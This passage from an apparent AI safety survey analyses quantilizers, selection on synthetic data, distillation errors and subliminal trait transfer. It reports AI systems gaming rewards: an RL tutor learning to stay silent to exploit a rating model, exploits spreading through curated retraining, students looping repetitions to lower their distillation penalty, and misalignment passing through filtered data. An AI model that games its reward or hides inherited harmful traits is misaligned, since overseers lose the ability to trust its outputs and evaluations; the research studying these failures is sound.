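2. A person picks one of them, with probability proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how much people like output x.
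3. The next model learns the distribution of the picks.

An output's probability gets multiplied in each round by the average, over the other K − 1 outputs, of

K·e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + the sum of e^r for the others).

This factor is always less than K, so the combined factor over t rounds is less than Kᵗ. As K grows, the factor for each round approaches e^r(x) divided by the current average of e^r. In that limit, t rounds give the same result as one run of KL-penalized reinforcement learning with β = 1/t, even though nobody computed a reward or a penalty.

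Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r)/e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward the initial model can reach. As long as the outputs differ in reward, the average keeps rising. It therefore approaches its maximum, and the variance of the reward goes to zero.

The proof assumes that each new model fits the picks perfectly, which requires unlimited data and capacity, and that people keep the same preferences in every round. It also assumes that the reward has an upper limit and that the initial model gives some probability to outputs arbitrarily close to that limit. If the initial model also gives positive probability to outputs exactly at the limit, a stronger result holds, and the process converges to the initial distribution restricted to those outputs.

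That end point is a quantilizer of the initial model, with q equal to the share of its outputs that have the highest reward. So the cap does not grow forever. If one output in a thousand has the highest reward, no output ever becomes more than a thousand times as likely as it was initially. But if the outputs with the highest reward are harmful, the process ends with a model that produces only harmful outputs.

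Repeated selection can produce a near-maximizer within five generations, even though each generation involves only sampling, picking and copying. In the example of the clerks who handle complaints, if the reward is the score divided by 20 and K is very large, the share of actions that delete the complaints rises from 1% to 9% after one round, 36% after two, 71% after three and 97% after five.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the process on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They started with an image generator trained on the 50,000 training photographs. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, selected using a reward computed by a separate classifier. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the generated images within ten rounds.

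The other reward they tried, the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class, is more relevant to hidden costs. The classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so the classes became increasingly unequal over the rounds, even though the reward looks like a neutral measure of clarity. Average reward and precision, a standard measure of how realistic generated images are, both rose steadily, so a developer watching only those two numbers would have seen nothing wrong.

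### Keeping human data in the training set

Ferbach and colleagues also study a version in which each new model learns from a mixture of selected samples and real data. The reward still ends up higher than at the start, and if the share of real data is large enough, the KL divergence from the real data never exceeds a fixed limit. Their proof also establishes a ratio bound, which gives a cost bound that the KL limit alone would not.

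Let h be the share of human data, and suppose that in some round no output is more than C times as likely as in the human data. Selection multiplies this by at most K, so the next model's ratio is at most

h + (1 − h)·K·C.

This is no larger than C if C = h/(1 − K(1 − h)), which is positive only when h is above 1 − 1/K. So if the first model matches the human data and h is above that threshold, the cap C holds after any number of rounds. The argument depends only on the selection's cap, K, so it also applies to a quantilizer, with 1/q in place of K.

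With four candidates, as on Midjourney, C is 1.5 when 90% of the data is human and 4 when 80% is. At 75%, the guarantee disappears. If 95% of the data were human in each of the three rounds at q = 0.1 in the table at the start, their total factor would fall from 1,000 to 1.9, and more rounds of the same kind would not raise it further. The limit after the final quantilizer would be 0.019% instead of 10%.

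Developers who turn to synthetic data because human data is scarce may not have enough human data to reach these shares. The process may also be stable at lower shares. On CIFAR-10, with two thirds real images, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the reward rose and then leveled off. If each of the 2,500 kept images was chosen over 19 others, as seems likely from the numbers, the theorem would have required more than 95% real images.

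Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, find the same threshold using a different method. They let raters differ from one another and make random errors. With a human share above 1 − 1/K, the process converges to a single distribution, and small changes in the reward only slightly affect the result of each round.

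Without human data the process still converges, but a change in the reward too small to matter in a single quantilizer can completely change the end point. Suppose two responses are equally likely and a reward model rates one of them 0.001 higher by mistake. With large K, the odds in favor of that response after t rounds are e^(0.001t) to 1, which is about 1.01 to 1 after ten rounds and 148 to 1 after 5,000.

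### Bad curators, several rewards and other models

Some of the people who pick outputs may want the model to get worse. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) describes a company that pays users to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform. A fraction φ of the picks then follows a malicious reward, and the rest follows the true one. The true reward still rises toward its maximum if the covariance between e^r for the two rewards is positive, but it may fall or oscillate if the covariance is negative.

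The same result applies to honest raters with a blind spot, because the formula depends only on their choices. Wei and Zhang add that mixing in real data doesn't guarantee improvement when the covariance is negative. It is still enough to bound the cost. An output has to be among the K candidates before anyone can pick it, so the cap of K per round holds even under sabotage. If the human share is large enough, the lasting cap C holds too, so saboteurs can stop a model from improving but can't push its expected cost above C times the human one.

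Developers may also switch between rewards. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, let each pick follow one reward with probability w and another with probability 1 − w. They assume that:

- the best outputs for the two rewards form two separate groups, and the initial model gives both groups some probability;
- outputs outside both groups lose probability in every round.

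If the other group also scores low enough under each reward, the model keeps both groups. As the rewards overlap less in what they favor, the first group's share approaches w. Falahati and colleagues call this outcome a fair compromise because, in an idealized case, it matches the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to divide gains between parties with different aims.

This prevents collapse, but it can preserve harmful outputs as reliably as minority tastes. Suppose 90% of picks follow a sound reward and 10% follow a flawed one that scores harmful outputs highest. The harmful outputs' share then approaches 10%, even if it began at one in a million, and a 0.1-quantilizer using the flawed score could choose from them every time. Requiring each output to score well on both rewards would be safer than splitting the picks between them, because the sound reward could then exclude harmful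 outputs that score well on the flawed one.

Models also train on one another's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that do this, such as one that writes captions for images and one that makes images from captions. The models stabilize if both keep a large enough share of real data in their training sets. The proof assumes a loss function with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have. Experiments with image and language models still agreed with the theory.

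In this kind of analysis, more human curation always improves a single model's long-run alignment with its users. But when two models train on each other's outputs, more curation of one model's data can make that model less aligned, even if its developer filters carefully. The curation changes the model's outputs, which change the other model, whose outputs then become training data for the first.

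The composition rule extends to datasets drawn from several sources. If shares w₁, w₂ and so on come from sources with caps C₁, C₂ and so on, all relative to the same human distribution, the dataset's cap is w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + ⋯. The most heavily selected source can dominate this sum even when it supplies little of the data. If 99% of the examples have a cap of 10 and 1% have a cap of a million, the overall cap is about 10,000.

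### Feeding an agent's successes back into training

Sam Marks proposed using this kind of loop on purpose in the 2022 post *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. An agent first learns to predict recorded human play, including the score each episode earned. When asked for a high-scoring episode, it then acts as a high-scoring human would. Adding the agent's own episodes to its training data is meant to take it beyond human ability.

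The version Marks liked best asks for a score at, say, the 95th percentile of past episodes and raises the target as scores improve, which makes it a quantilizer whose base distribution shifts over time. Marks hoped new behavior would become common slowly enough for people to notice, for example, the first attempts at deception and give them negative feedback. Marks also warned that an agent left running for long enough might come to treat deception or exploiting its reward as normal.

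A commenter thought the change would be sudden, because an agent that usually scores around 100 and stumbles on an exploit worth 10,000 points would learn that it had been wrong about the range of possible scores, and might switch to the exploit at once. Marks replied that the agent instead keeps a memory of, say, 10,000 episodes and learns to behave like the top 500. If only one of those 500 used the exploit, an agent that always used it would predict the other 499 very badly.

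Marks's reply is right about an agent that samples accurately from its memory, but "slowly" is misleading. Such an agent uses the exploit in one episode out of 500. If it refills the memory with 10,000 new episodes, about 20 of them contain the exploit. Those 20 are 4% of the next top 500, so the second refill contains about 400 exploits and the third about 8,000. In the fourth, every episode contains the exploit. To stop this growth, feedback has to remove more than 95% of the exploits in each refill.

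Marks suggests always drawing a fixed share of the data, such as half, from the original human episodes. With 5% selection, this reduces the exploit's growth from twentyfold to tenfold per refill. The exploit still fills the top 500 by the third refill, after which the agent always uses it. The ratio argument above requires more than 95% human episodes.

Selecting episodes by their outcome has another problem, which a comment under the post describes as an optimism bias. Suppose 10% of episodes contain a gamble that wins a fortune a quarter of the time and otherwise loses everything. The wins are 2.5% of all episodes, so they make up half of the top 5%. An agent that imitates the top 5% gambles half the time, but it still loses three quarters of its gambles, so its rate of ruin rises from 7.5% to 37.5%. This fivefold increase is within the cost bound, which allows a 20-fold increase, but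 someone who inspected the selected data would have found it safe because it contained no losses.

### Retraining without selection

In a reply to Marks, another researcher, Tomek Korbak, asked where the improvement comes from. If the model merely generated whole episodes, including its own guesses at the scores, and trained on all of them, it should not change on average. The reason is a short calculation. Training on a sample x moves the model's parameters in the direction ∇log π(x), where π is the model's distribution. Averaged over the model's own samples, this is

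Σ π(x)·∇log π(x) = Σ ∇π(x) = ∇ Σ π(x) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. Korbak concluded that the agent needs access to a real environment, and Marks agreed that in the proposal the environment supplies the scores and observations.

Any finite sample differs a little from the distribution it came from, so a student can accumulate errors over generations even when the average change is zero. Unlike these sampling errors, a selection step favors high scores. It gives some samples more weight than they had under the model, so the average change is no longer zero.

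Selection weakens a quantilizer's bound on harm whether a person or a machine wrote the text. In the composition rule, a generation that copies its predecessor's unselected output has q = 1 and leaves the total factor unchanged, so a model ten such generations removed from human text could in principle have the same harm rate as the people who wrote it. Selecting from human-written text does raise the factor. If editors print one manuscript in a hundred, a harmful passage can be a hundred times as common in the magazine as among the submissions, and a quantilizer trained on the magazine starts with that much less protection.

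## Errors introduced when a student copies its source

The composition rule holds only if the student copies its source exactly, and no trained student does. Because its data and capacity are limited, a student will produce some outputs that its source never does, and a quantilizer can make those outputs common if they score well.

### What training penalizes

On responses from a source T, supervised fine-tuning lowers the average loss E_T[−log S(y)], where S(y) is the student's probability for response y. Compared with a perfect copy, a student pays an extra

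KL(T‖S) = E_T[log(T(y)/S(y))].

This average runs over the source's responses. If the source often gives a response that the student hardly ever gives, the extra loss is large. A response that the source never gives doesn't enter the average, so giving it probability raises the student's loss only by taking probability away from responses the source does give.

Suppose a teacher never takes a certain harmful action, and its student takes it once in 10,000 samples but otherwise copies the teacher perfectly. Each of the teacher's responses is 0.9999 times as likely under the student, so the extra loss is −log 0.9999, or about 0.0001 nats. The total loss on a 500-token response might be 250 nats, so the mistake raises it by less than a millionth. A quantilizer with the teacher as its base would never take the harmful action, but if that action has the highest score, a quantilizer with the student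 as its base takes it 10% of the time at q = 0.001 and every time at q = 0.0001.

A real language model gives every action some probability. If the teacher gives the action a probability of one in a trillion and the student makes it 100 million times as likely, the student's extra loss is still only about 0.0001 nats.

Training does control the opposite ratio, T(y)/S(y), to some extent. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that next-token prediction implicitly gives a model good coverage, meaning enough probability on high-quality responses for methods such as best-of-n to find them. So a quantilizer built on a well-trained student will usually have good responses to choose from. But the cost bound requires a limit on S(y)/T(y), which would keep bad responses rare.

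Inexact copying can raise the student's harm rate only by a limited amount. Let δ be the total variation distance between student and source, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of responses. If the source's harm rate is p, the student's is at most p + δ, and the quantilizer's is at most (p + δ)/q. If the severity of harm has no upper limit, δ doesn't limit the expected harm, because the student might give a response that the source never gives, and that response could be arbitrarily harmful.

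Later selection magnifies earlier copying errors. Suppose one human action in a million is harmful, a first model copies people with δ = 0.0001, and a second model copies the top tenth of the first model's outputs with the same δ. If a user then quantilizes the second model at q = 0.1, the limit on the harm rate is

((p + δ)/0.1 + δ)/0.1 ≈ 1.1%.

With exact copies, it would be 0.01%. About nine tenths of the 1.1% comes from the first model's copying error, which passes through both rounds of selection.

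### Training in the other direction

Developers can also train a student to lower KL(S‖T), the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's own responses. The usual reason, according to *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026), is that a small student can't reproduce everything a teacher does, and reverse KL lets it concentrate on what it can manage while discouraging responses the teacher would rarely give.

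The reverse KL divergence is closer to what a quantilizer needs. It is infinite if the teacher's probability of the harmful action is exactly zero. If the teacher's probability is one in a trillion and the student's is one in 10,000, the divergence is about 0.0017 nats, which is 17 times the forward penalty but still tiny. The penalty also has no effect until the student produces the action during training, which may seldom happen at one sample in 10,000.

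Liu and colleagues prove guarantees on how small a student's reverse KL divergence can become, given enough data. For some of these guarantees, they assume that no trajectory (a full sequence of situations and actions) is more than a fixed number of times as likely under any candidate student as under the teacher. This assumption is itself a ratio bound, so the theorems that rely on it can't be used to prove one for a quantilizer.

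### Why a good imitation can be a poor anchor

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) points out that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two things can both be close to a third and still be far from each other. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and a model of that person takes it with a small probability ε/2. An agent that behaves exactly like the model has a KL divergence of zero from it. The person's divergence from the model is less than ε, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. Keeping an agent near an imitation of someone therefore doesn't keep it near that person, even when the imitation's training loss is almost perfect.

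Their main theorem shows that a much better imitator wouldn't solve the problem. It concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can fully carry out. The predictor considers every computable hypothesis about the data, each written as a program, and gives it a prior weight of 2^(−length), where length is the program's size in bits. It learns from a long record of trusted people's actions, and its predictions serve as the base policy for an agent that maximizes a utility function U.

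Now take an event E that has never happened before. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. For every program that predicts people's actions, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts actions that nearly maximize U. The extra code describes E, U, the level of utility to reach and a search procedure. Call its length Δ bits.
2. The longer program's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the shorter one's.
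3. Both programs predict the record equally well, because E isn't in it. Training data therefore can't change the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's total weight is on programs that predict near-maximizing behavior. If π* is the near-maximizing policy, the predictor gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under π*.

Therefore, π* has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator, however differently the people would have behaved. Imitating people uses none of the budget, so an agent with a budget that large can imitate them until something new happens and then start maximizing.

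More training data helps only by making new events harder to describe, and this happens extremely slowly. For example, no system has yet reached its billionth hour of operation, which is easy to describe, and there will always be another milestone ahead that is just as simple. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

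The theorem is about KL budgets, but step 4 gives a ratio bound, so it applies to quantilizers too. A cap of 1/q allows π* in full once q is 2^(−Δ) or smaller. This is not very worrying for a single decision. If Δ were 100 bits, which seems low for code that includes a search procedure, q would have to be below 10^(−30), whereas q = 0.001 allows only about 10 bits of selection. But an agent that quantilizes each decision separately at q = 0.001 gets about 10 more bits with each one, so its cap for the whole sequence reaches 100 bits after about ten decisions.

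The theorem also shows only that such a policy exists within the budget. Real training might never find it, and a language model is very different from Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues defend the idealization by arguing that if extremely careful and open-minded reasoning goes wrong in this way, increasingly careful learning systems might too.

### An agent that learned to say nothing

They also looked for the effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, before any instruction tuning. In a written conversation between a tutor and a pupil, Mixtral wrote the pupil's lines and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the tutor's. A separate model rated how positive each of the pupil's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of the ratings. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's design limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral over the conversation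 to either 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the tutor learned to say nothing. The pupil then said nothing either, which the rating model scored as neutral, at 0.5. The tutor also switched from double to single spacing so that more empty replies would fit into the conversation. It used much of its budget on the first few replies. Staying silent after that used almost none, because Mixtral assigns high probability to a pattern continuing once it has started. With 10 nats, the tutor couldn't stay completely silent, but it used nearly all of its budget trying and had moderate success.

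GPT-3.5 Turbo, as judge, preferred the untrained Mixtral tutor to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the KL budget, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often. A small KL divergence per token therefore gives little assurance that an agent will behave well in a long conversation.

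A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher repeatedly say nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent is further from human conversation than from Mixtral, so this behavior is probably more likely under Mixtral than in human conversation. They didn't measure how often it occurs in human text, so their inference is a guess, though a reasonable one.

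The experiment is less discouraging for quantilizers than for KL budgets. If the 10-nat agent failed to enforce silence because its budget was too small, then a completely silent conversation has a probability below one in 22,000 under Mixtral, and a 0.01-quantilizer choosing among whole conversations would choose a silent one in under 0.5% of cases. The experiment also tested only part of the theory. The theorem relies on near-optimal policies having short descriptions, and although silence is simple and scores well, its simplicity doesn't come from its high score.

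### Copying an imperfect teacher too closely

In distillation, the teacher often imitates something better, so a student can get closer to the teacher while moving away from what the teacher was meant to imitate. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, call this teacher hacking. It differs from ordinary overfitting because the student's match to the teacher keeps improving on prompts held out from training.

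Nobody can compute a student's divergence from human experts, so the researchers put a third model, the oracle, in the experts' place. The oracle was Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters. The teachers and students were smaller T5 models with 77 million, 250 million or 800 million parameters. The experiment had two stages:

1. The oracle answered a set of prompts, and both teacher and student learned from its answers. There were 25,000 prompts for summarizing news articles, 50,000 for translating English into German and 100,000 for following general instructions.
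2. The student then learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on a larger set of prompts (200,000, 450,000 and 500,000 respectively), without any further contact with the oracle.

In the main test, an 800-million-parameter teacher wrote one summary per article, and a 250-million-parameter student trained on this fixed set for 50 passes. The student's divergence from the teacher kept falling, but its divergence from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Plotting one divergence against the other gives a U-shaped curve.

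The rise disappeared when the teacher or the student wrote new responses for every pass, and it didn't appear in the first one to three passes over the fixed data. Using fewer prompts with several responses each made it worse, while adding more responses for every prompt made it milder. Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that variety in the data prevents teacher hacking. They also found a warning sign that doesn't require an oracle. With fresh data, the student's divergence from the teacher falls along a straight line on a log-log plot against training time, and teacher hacking coincides with a departure from that line.

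This is fairly good news for distillation, since a developer can avoid the problem by generating more text. But the experiment measured average divergence on ordinary tasks, which can fall even as a rare harmful response becomes more common.

The divergences were also large, with the student's divergence from the teacher running from about 18 nats down to about 7 in the summarization plots. If a teacher never does something harmful and KL(T‖S) is κ, the student's harm rate can be as high as 1 − e^(−κ). At 0.0001 nats that is one in 10,000, as in the example above. At 7 nats it is 99.9%, so the bound rules out almost nothing. Most of the 7 nats surely comes from harmless differences in wording, but the divergence alone doesn't establish that.

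### Students that steer the teacher's predictions

Fresh data doesn't always prevent copying errors. In on-policy distillation, which many recent open models use, the student writes a response and the teacher supplies a probability for each token, given the student's text so far. Training adjusts the student's probability for each token according to how it compares with the teacher's. Because the teacher's predictions depend on what the student has already written, the student can learn to write text that brings those predictions closer to its own.

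*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found students doing this by repeating themselves. One student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times in its answer to a math problem. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of responses with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during training. In a controlled test, repeating a phrase 16 times cut the KL divergence between student and teacher 63-fold. When the teacher had to write the most probable continuation of the start of a student's loop, it kept the loop going in 93% of cases.

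Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared a Qwen3 student with its teacher on contest mathematics:

| Model | Severe repetition | Reached the length limit | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher (4 billion parameters) | 0% | 2.1% | 19.6% |
| Student before distillation (1.7 billion) | 4.2% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| Student after distillation | 38.0% | 99.4% | 5.4% |

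This is a clear practical example of a missing ratio bound. None of the teacher's sampled responses had severe repetition, but more than a third of its student's did. Sampling from the teacher would not have revealed the problem, because the teacher never started these loops and only assigned high probability to the repeated text once the student had started one. The Mixtral tutor's silence incurred little penalty for the same reason.

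Cui and colleagues treat the teacher's probability as a reward, and they found that even before distillation, this teacher rated the student's longest and most repetitive responses highest. On-policy distillation therefore selects among the student's responses as well as copying the teacher, and it can make a student's existing fault more common. Distillation worked well in two other pairs, where the teacher rated correct and concise answers highest. One student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, with no severe repetition. The trained students still solved only problems that the original student could solve in up to 1,024 attempts.

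The loops are preventable. Ignoring responses that reached the length limit let the collapsing student recover, and training it first on ordinary examples avoided the problem. Yu and colleagues used the teacher's 16 most probable tokens at each position, including ones the student hadn't generated, and limited each token's effect on training. Average accuracy rose from 6.9% to 20.3%, and responses became about a third as long. But repetition is easy to spot, and neither team looked for harmful content, to which a teacher might assign equally high probability once a student had begun it.

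### People and models as sources

A model that learns directly from people makes copying errors, as Carey's pinball networks apparently did. A student that learns from such a model has two sets of errors, the teacher's and its own. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if people's harm rate is p, the teacher is within δ₁ of people, and the student is within δ₂ of the teacher, then the student's harm rate is at most p + δ₁ + δ₂.

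The second error is much easier to study than the first. A developer can draw as many responses from a teacher as the computing budget allows, including responses to situations that people have never faced, and can compute the teacher's probability for any text. People can't supply such probabilities. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that, as a result, demonstrations are enough to calculate KL(expert‖learner) but not KL(learner‖expert), which is needed to detect actions the expert would never take.

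When the source is a teacher model, a developer can compute both the student's probability for a response, S(y), and the teacher's, T(y). If the developer in the first example draws a million responses from the student and computes S(y)/T(y) for each, the harmful action will appear about 100 times, each time with an enormous ratio. The developer can therefore find it without having thought of that harm in advance, which no ordinary safety test allows. The check covers only the prompts the developer tries, and it misses any harm the teacher shares because it detects only differences from the teacher.

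The developer can also impose a ratio bound directly. If the system returns response y with probability

min(S(y), R·T(y))

and otherwise declines to answer, no response is more than R times as likely as it is under the teacher. The expected cost is then at most R times the teacher's, assuming that declining is harmless. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, develop a related method for any number of models. It draws a response from one of them at random and tends to accept it only if enough of the others also find it likely. After R failed attempts it gives no answer. Its risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models, where the user chooses s and doesn't need to know which models those are.

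Models rarely agree on exact wording. If a student's typical response is about 1,100 (e⁷) times as likely under the student as under the teacher, a cap of R = 10 rejects it 99% of the time. Raising R to 1,100 would let most responses through, but the guarantee would only limit expected cost to 1,100 times the teacher's. Kalai and colleagues also call low overlap, even between harmless models, a crucial limitation.

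### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that avoids inventing actions by being pessimistic about its own predictions. It keeps many models of the demonstrator and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it considers only the models with enough weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

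If the true model of the demonstrator is among those it takes seriously, the minimum can't exceed the demonstrator's real probability. An action that the demonstrator never takes gets a probability of zero, whatever the other models predict. The 2024 paper proposes this imitator as a base for KL-limited agents, and it would suit a quantilizer just as well. Let m(a) be the minimum and D(a) the demonstrator's probability. Then

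Q(a) ≤ m(a)/q ≤ D(a)/q,

which is the original cost bound with no term for copying error.

In a toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent. Of 32,768 steps, about 12,300 called for a recommendation, and the imitator asked for help with about 487 of these on average, or 4%. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

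The proven guarantees are much weaker than this result. If the models in the example start with equal weights, the theorem only bounds the sum of θ³ over all steps at about 10⁵⁰. The method also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic, since no program matches a person exactly. It takes too much computation to run on anything like a language model. A small ensemble of models might approximate it, but the 2024 paper expresses reluctance to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble may have missed the hypothesis that matters. Students that learned from the same data could easily share a mistake, and the minimum would then contain it too.

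A teacher model would make some of this easier. It is a program, so the set of candidates can include it exactly, at least if the students are as large as the teacher. It can be queried at any time, and it gives its whole distribution instead of a single choice. Liu and colleagues show that when a student learns from its own attempts, full distributions can greatly reduce the data it needs.

Full distributions also fix a flaw in the original scheme. When the imitator asks a person, the person chooses from all of D, including the probability the imitator has already assigned. An action's total probability can therefore reach m(a) + θD(a), or up to 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, and this excess compounds over many steps. If the teacher reports D, the system can instead draw from the unused part, D(a) − m(a). The total is then exactly D(a) at every step, so there is no excess to compound.

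How much compute this would take depends on how much the students' predictions differ. If their minimums add up to 0.99 at each token, a 500-token response requires about five calls to the teacher. The teacher has to process the preceding text on each call, but this is much faster than generating text one token at a time. Developers already use a similar method, speculative decoding, to save time. A small model drafts several tokens, and a large one checks them together and replaces those it rejects, so the output follows the large model's distribution exactly.

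The teacher's answers remove only the student's copying error. The students are most likely to disagree in unusual situations, where the teacher's training data may also be thin and its answer may be a guess. A person asked the same question could investigate before answering, or refuse to act. A system could keep that option by using several teachers and passing a question to a person only when the teachers disagree. This would take far less human time than having a person answer every question on which the students disagree.

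## Traits a student inherits without visible signs in the data

A student can differ from its teacher through copying errors, but it can also inherit traits that nothing in the training data reveals. Reading the data is therefore an incomplete check on a synthetic base. If 100,000 examples contain nothing harmful, a model that fits them well should rarely do harm on similar requests. But the base distribution also covers requests unlike any in the data, where the examples determine the model's behavior only indirectly.

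### A fondness for owls, passed on in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed how misleading clean data can be. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The experiments ran as follows:

1. The researchers gave a model some trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). This model was the teacher.
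2. The teacher generated data on an unrelated subject: number sequences, computer code or worked solutions to math problems.
3. A filter removed anything that referred to the trait. For number sequences, it kept only answers in a strict format.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the original model, without the trait, on the remaining data. This was the student.
5. They asked the student questions that would reveal the trait, such as what its favorite animal was.

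In one experiment, the teacher was GPT-4.1, prompted to love a particular animal or tree, and the students trained on number sequences it generated. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), these students named the teacher's favorite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite. Training on number sequences therefore doesn't by itself explain the preference.

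Misalignment passed to students in the same way. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its number sequences made students misaligned even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Its solutions to math problems also made students misaligned, even though the filter kept only correct answers with harmless reasoning. Control students trained on aligned teachers' solutions stayed aligned. One student's answer became the title of Hughes's news article about the study, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

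The math experiment is closest to what developers do, because many of them filter reasoning traces by their final answers. When a trace exploits the tests in a programming task, a careful reader can at least see the shortcut in the code. Here, Cloud and colleagues read many examples and found no sign of the traits. Language models prompted to look for hidden traits couldn't reliably detect them, and neither could a model that received the examples in its prompt instead of training on them.

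Changing the student's base model gives the best evidence that the signal isn't an overlooked hint in the numbers. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to a student based on the same model, but not to one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a hint about owls, the Qwen student should have picked it up too. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model).

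### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the data is about, if both started from the same parameters. The reason is easiest to see for a model that learns to match numerical outputs by reducing squared error. Suppose the teacher has moved a small distance Δ from the shared starting point. On some input, its output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A training step of size η changes the student's parameters by

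Δ_S = η·Jᵀ(JΔ),

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ·Δ_S = η·‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. It moves partly in the same direction whenever that change affects the teacher's output on this input.

A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how data about numbers can transmit a fondness for owls. Let b be the model's fondness for owls and a + 0.1b be its score for some number. Raising the teacher's b by 1 raises this score by 0.1. Training a student from the same original model to match the new score raises its a by about 0.099 and its b by about 0.0099, so it gains about 1% of the fondness added to the teacher. Training on many numbers whose scores depend on the parameters in different ways could transmit much more. If the student came from a different model, in which the number's score is a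 − 0.1b, the same data would slightly reduce its fondness for owls.

The theorem gives a direction for one small step, but doesn't determine how much of the trait a student will have after training. An experiment with a small image classifier suggests that the student can acquire much of it. The student learned to recognize handwritten digits from a teacher's outputs, although its training included no images of digits and none of the outputs for digit classes.

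### Learning a steering vector

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the model's behavior toward a trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts largely like a steering vector, and that a student trained on numbers the teacher generates learns a similar vector.

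The teacher's vector is the average difference between its activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one. Removing this vector while the teacher generated data left the student with almost none of the trait, even though the teacher still had the prompt. Adding the vector without the prompt gave the student the trait. In the trained student, undoing the change along its own learned vector removed more than half of the trait-related behavior.

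This helps explain why some traits don't transfer. Four of the 16 animal vectors (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had no effect when added directly to the model, and students acquired no preference for any of those animals. It also fits the failure of traits to transfer between different models, which represent the same idea in different directions. A vector from OLMo, an open model, made number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats harder to predict.

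Students also learned random steering vectors that correspond to no recognizable trait. A student can therefore inherit something from its teacher and still pass tests for every trait its developer thought of. Blank and colleagues don't think steering vectors account for the whole effect, and most of their teachers got the trait from a prompt.

### Where the effect fails

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and added actors, politicians and a task in which the teacher continues a sequence of chess moves. They couldn't repeat the GPT-4.1 experiments because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of that model. In Qwen the effect was strong, in Gemma it was weaker, and in Ministral they found almost none. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well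 than numbers did. A few results went the wrong way, with Qwen students less likely to name elephants after learning from an elephant-loving teacher.

The most striking result was for politicians. A control student named Donald Trump as its favorite in about 0.06% of answers, while a student of the Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%. Qwen normally refuses 20–25% of questions about favorite politicians, and the students also refused less often after this training.

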